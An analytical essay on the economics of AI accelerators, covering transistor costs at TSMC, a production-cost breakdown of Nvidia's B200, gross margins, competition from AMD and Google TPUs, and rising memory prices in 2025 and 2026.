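Transistors may become more expensive with the next generations of chips. Bajarin (2026), in *Foundry Economics in the AI Age*, estimates that a billion transistors on a large AI chip cost about $5.40 to make with TSMC's 5-nanometre process and will cost about $11 with its upcoming A16 process. Bajarin is more confident about the increase than about the exact figures, and gives a range for A16 from the high single digits to the low teens. One cause is that factories have become more expensive. Capacity for 50,000 wafers a month cost about $16 billion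 at 5 nanometres and costs an estimated $28 to $30 billion for the newest processes, partly because manufacturers can reuse less of their old equipment.

If Bajarin is right, the cost of a transistor will have doubled in about six years. Nvidia has not yet faced most of this increase, because its Blackwell chips use a version of the 5-nanometre process. TrendForce (2025) reported that Nvidia would probably be the first to adopt A16, for its later Feynman generation.

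### What a Blackwell GPU costs to make

Wafer prices have so far had little direct effect on what buyers pay for AI chips, because the silicon is a small part of the production cost and a tiny part of the price. Epoch AI's *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half* breaks down the cost of a Blackwell GPU that sells for $30,000 to $40,000:

| Component | Cost | Share of production cost (percent) |
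|---|---|---|
| High-bandwidth memory | $2,900 | 45 |
| Advanced packaging | $1,100 | 17 |
| Dies and memory lost in failed packages | $1,000 | 16 |
| Two processor dies | $900 | 14 |
| Other parts and assembly | $500 | 8 |
| Total | $6,400 | 100 |

The figure for the dies can be checked from Epoch AI's assumptions that a wafer costs $17,000 and about 60 percent of its dies work. Each die measures about 800 square millimetres, so roughly 65 fit on a wafer and 39 of them work. A working die therefore costs about $440 and a pair about $870. The pair has 208 billion transistors, so a billion transistors cost a little over $4, not far from Bajarin's estimate for the same generation.

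Even at $45,000 a wafer, the two dies would cost only about $2,400 if the yield stayed the same. But the price could rise by more than the extra $1,500. A company that keeps its margin at 80 percent charges five dollars for every dollar of production cost, so it would raise the price by $7,500.

The size of the dies is a more immediate limit. A manufacturer prints each die by shining light through a mask, and one exposure can cover only a limited area. Nvidia's largest dies are already close to that limit, so Nvidia could not add many more transistors by making a single die bigger, and instead joined two dies in one package. This makes a faster GPU but does little to make arithmetic cheaper, since the second die costs as much as the first. The B200 has 2.6 times as many transistors as the H100 but only 1.3 times as many per die, whereas a new process used to double the number that fit in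 the same area.

Large dies are also more likely to contain defects, so Nvidia designs in spare circuits and switches off the ones that don't work. According to Del Sozzo and colleagues, the full H100 die has 18,432 cores for ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, but the products Nvidia sells use either 16,896 or 14,592 of them. Selling partly defective dies is much cheaper than throwing them away, but buyers can use only 79 to 92 percent of the cores.

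Memory costs more than three times as much as the processor dies. The H100 has 80 GB of memory, the B200 has 192 GB at around $15 per GB, and the B300 has 288 GB. Epoch AI estimates that, across AI chips from Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon, memory rose from 52 percent of component costs in early 2024 to 63 percent in late 2025, while processor dies stayed near 13 percent. Halving the cost of a transistor on the processor would therefore cut component costs by only 6 or 7 percent.

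Packaging is expensive partly because it can fail. When a package fails its tests, the dies and memory in it are lost. If 80 percent of packages pass, each good GPU requires 1.25 sets of dies and memory on average, which adds about $950 to its cost. Epoch AI's range for this loss is $420 to $1,700. The loss should shrink as TSMC gains experience, making it one of the few production costs likely to fall soon.

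### Nvidia's margin

At the reported selling prices, Nvidia's gross margin on a B200 is about 80 percent. Epoch AI puts the company-wide margin lower, at about 73 percent, and Bajarin puts gross margins on GPUs in the mid-70s. Nvidia earns most of its Blackwell revenue from servers and racks, which include other parts that probably carry lower margins.

The gross margin also has to pay for development. Nvidia spent about $10 billion developing Blackwell, according to TweakTown's *NVIDIA spent $10 billion on developing its next-generation Blackwell GPU*. Epoch AI assumes 4.5 to 5 million units in its cost model, so development adds $2,000 to $2,200 per GPU, or about a third of the production cost.

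A high gross margin makes computation more expensive, but it affects the growth rate of price-performance only if the margin changes. The price is the production cost divided by (1 − m), where m is the gross margin. Suppose the margin rises from 60 to 75 percent over seven years. The price then rises from 2.5 to 4 times the production cost, a 1.6-fold increase unrelated to technology. If price-performance would otherwise have doubled every 1.75 years, it would instead double every 2.1 years.

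The reported margins make the final margin in that example realistic. The starting margin is harder to establish for datacenter GPUs, because Nvidia then earned most of its revenue from gaming cards, and its company-wide margin mainly reflected those. But rising margins can explain only part of the gap. In the extreme case that Nvidia's gross margin on datacenter GPUs rose from zero in 2007 to 80 percent in 2025, the increase would have raised prices fivefold. Without it, FP16 price-performance in constant dollars would have doubled every 1.5 years instead of every 1.9, still much slower than the 1.1 years that Nordhaus found after 1980.

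More recently, Nvidia's margin per chip seems to have fallen. TechRadar cites estimates by the investment firm Raymond James that an H100 costs $3,320 to make and a B200 more than $6,000. The table compares the two chips using that figure for the H100, Epoch AI's figure for the B200, a price of $30,000 for the H100 in 2023 and the middle of the reported range for the B200:

| Measure | H100 | B200 | Ratio |
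|---|---|---|---|
| Peak FP8 speed (TFLOP/s) | 1,980 | 5,000 | 2.5 |
| Transistors (billions) | 80 | 208 | 2.6 |
| Production cost | $3,320 | $6,400 | 1.9 |
| Price | $30,000 | $35,000 | 1.2 |
| Speed per transistor | | | 0.97 |
| Transistors per dollar of production cost | | | 1.35 |
| Production cost as a share of price (percent) | 11 | 18 | 1.65 |
| Speed per dollar of price | | | 2.2 |

Price-performance in FP8 rose 2.2-fold in the two years between the chips' releases, which is a doubling every 1.8 years. But speed per dollar of production cost rose only 1.3-fold, a doubling every five years. Most of the improvement came from a smaller markup. (Buyers who can use 4-bit numbers gained another factor of two.)

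The prices are uncertain. TechRadar reports that the H100 sold for $25,000 to $40,000 when demand peaked. But even with the lowest price for the H100 and the highest for the B200, production cost rises from 13 percent of the price for the H100 to 16 percent for the B200. The comparison covers only the GPU, so it leaves out any change in what Nvidia earns on the servers and racks around it.

So rising margins don't explain the slow progress since 2023. If anything, price-performance has recently grown faster than it would have at a constant margin over manufacturing costs.

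### Margins in the 1990s

Changing margins also affected chip prices in the years when computing got cheaper fastest. In *Shifting Trends in Semiconductor Prices and the Pace of Technological Progress*, Aizcorbe, Oliner and Sichel (2006) studied Intel's processors and Micron's memory chips. They split the price of a transistor into its average cost and a markup calculated from each company's operating profit.

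After adjusting for quality, processor prices fell 30 percent a year from 1988 to 1994, 63 percent a year from 1994 to 2001, and about 40 percent a year from 2001 to 2004. Statistical tests confirmed that the trend changed in both 1994 and 2001. A recovery in Intel's markup accounts for much of the slowdown after 2001. But if the last period starts in 2000, before the markup dropped, slower cost reductions become the main cause.

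The results for memory chips are clearer. Micron's cost per transistor fell almost 25 percent a year from 1990 to 1995, but its price per transistor fell only about 13.5 percent a year because its markup was rising. From 1995 to 2001, the markup fell and prices dropped much faster. The reversal in markup explains most of that acceleration, although costs also began to fall nearly twice as fast as before.

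Aizcorbe and colleagues also cite earlier research that attributed part of the fast decline in processor prices in the late 1990s to competition between Intel and AMD. Competition therefore accounts for some of the historical rate that AI chips don't match, and it can't keep cutting prices once margins are low. Shorter technology cycles also contributed, and Aizcorbe and colleagues find good evidence that the industry sped up at some point between 1993 and 1998.

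### Competition and Google's chips

Nvidia has over 90 percent of the datacenter GPU market and has had less competition than Intel had in the 1990s. When Nvidia introduced matrix units in 2017, its best GPU was 5.1 times as fast in FP16 as AMD's. AMD has since caught up, and in 2025 its best GPU was 12 percent faster than Nvidia's in FP16. But Del Sozzo and colleagues doubt that this is enough to threaten Nvidia's position, partly because Nvidia's software works better and more developers use it. A buyer who switches to AMD may spend any savings on engineers' time.

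TSMC, Nvidia's main supplier, also has little competition. Tom's Hardware reports that TSMC has no competition from Intel and only limited competition from Samsung in making the 3- to 5-nanometre chips that other companies design.

Google avoids Nvidia's margin by designing its own chips. At the prices Epoch AI uses, Google's TPU v6e offers 5.9 times as much computing speed per dollar as the H100 did in 2025, while Nvidia's GB300 offers 2.3 times as much. But these prices are not directly comparable, as Epoch AI warns, because the TPU price is Google's own cost and the GB300 price includes Nvidia's margin.

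The TPU figure uses Google's cost while the GB300 figure uses a selling price, and this difference is large enough to explain the whole gap. Adding the GB300's extra memory and more expensive packaging to the estimate for the B200 gives a production cost of about $8,500, a fifth of the GB300's $42,000 price. At that cost, the GB300 would offer about 11 times as much speed per dollar as the H100 at the H100's selling price, or 8 times using the GB300's FP8 speed. Both figures are better than the TPU's. The comparison is slightly unfair to Google, whose cost includes its partners' profit, but the TPU's advantage still doesn't prove that its design is more efficient.

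Cheaper TPUs don't by themselves raise the growth rate, because a company that switches to them gets the benefit once. They could have a larger effect by forcing Nvidia to cut its prices. If its margin per chip fell from 80 to 60 percent, its prices would halve, and price-performance would double without any improvement in the hardware. At recent rates, that doubling would otherwise take almost two years.

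### Shortages and memory prices in 2025 and 2026

Shortages let sellers keep prices high even when production costs are low. In 2023 Nvidia's partners sold the H100 for $30,000 to $40,000, according to Tom's Hardware, when TSMC could not package enough chips to meet demand. The four largest American designers of AI chips used 98 or 99 percent of TSMC's most important packaging capacity in late 2024 and early 2025. TSMC then expanded that capacity quickly, and the four companies' share fell to between 83 and 86 percent for the rest of 2025. Over the same years, Epoch AI's estimate of the price of an H100 fell from $30,000 to $26,000.

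Memory then became the bottleneck. The same four companies used about two-thirds of the world's high-bandwidth memory in 2024 and about 90 percent in 2025. Epoch AI reports that their spending on components rose from $22 billion to $52 billion, with memory accounting for around $20 billion of the increase. That figure does not measure how much memory prices rose, because the companies made more chips and put more memory on each one.

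Other evidence also suggests that memory prices are rising in 2026. Castellano, who writes a newsletter for investors in the chip industry, says that supplies of high-bandwidth memory are constrained and that prices of ordinary memory chips are still rising. Castellano also cites a SemiAnalysis projection that memory's share of the cost of Nvidia's systems will rise from about 10 to 15 percent two years earlier to more than 30 percent by the end of 2026 and more than 40 percent during 2027. Bajarin reports that buyers have already claimed almost all high-bandwidth memory into 2028.

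An increase on this scale could noticeably slow the growth of price-performance. If memory goes from 12.5 to 30 percent of a system's price while the other parts cost the same as before, the system costs 25 percent more, and each dollar buys 20 percent less speed than it otherwise would. Over two and a half years, this would reduce growth from 49 percent a year to about 36 percent and lengthen the doubling time from 1.7 to 2.2 years. Part of the extra spending would buy more memory, though, which makes the systems more useful in ways that peak speed doesn't measure.

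Price-performance still grew rapidly up to the end of 2025. Buyers switched to Blackwell chips that year, and the lower markup and 4-bit arithmetic outweighed the extra cost of memory. They cannot offset that cost for long if memory prices continue to rise.

TSMC is raising its prices too. Tom's Hardware reported that prices for large AI chips would rise about 10 percent in 2026. TrendForce cites a range of 3 to 10 percent for advanced processes, and Culpium's *TSMC Clients Handed Price Hikes Across All Advanced Nodes* describes increases across processes that account for 75 percent of TSMC's wafer revenue. heise online's *Many chips become more expensive* had already reported that wafers of the kind Nvidia uses would go from about $18,000 to $20,000 by the end of 2025. These increases matter much less than memory. An extra 10 percent on wafers adds about $90 to the cost of a B200, or $450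 to its price if Nvidia keeps its margin at 80 percent.

### Manufacturing costs against margins

To match computing's rate after 1980, the FP16 price-performance of Nvidia's datacenter GPUs would have had to rise 140 times as much as it did between 2007 and 2025. The slower fall in the cost of transistors could alone explain most of this gap. Over 18 years, halving the cost every three years would have made transistors 64 times cheaper, and halving it every two years would have made them 512 times cheaper. If the cost instead fell 17 percent a year until 2014, as Intel reported, and then stopped falling, as Shah's chart suggests, transistors would be only 3.6 times cheaper by 2025. That would fall short of the two faster rates by factors of about 18 and 140.

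This calculation is crude. It applies Intel's costs to chips that TSMC made, and it leaves out changes that worked in opposite directions. GPUs were held back further because clock speeds no longer rose easily, but matrix units and lower-precision numbers made up much of the difference. Still, the slowdown is hard to explain without a cause of this size, because profit margins explain too little of it. A rise in gross margin from 60 to 75 percent accounts for a factor of 1.6, and even an extreme rise from zero to 80 percent accounts for only a factor of five.

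Margins matter more in comparisons with slower periods. The gap between Nvidia's GPUs and the average for computers since 1945 is a little under fivefold. A rise in margins from 60 to 75 percent would account for about 30 percent of that gap on a logarithmic scale. Over a few years, changes in margins can outweigh changes in manufacturing, as they appear to have done between the H100 and the B200.
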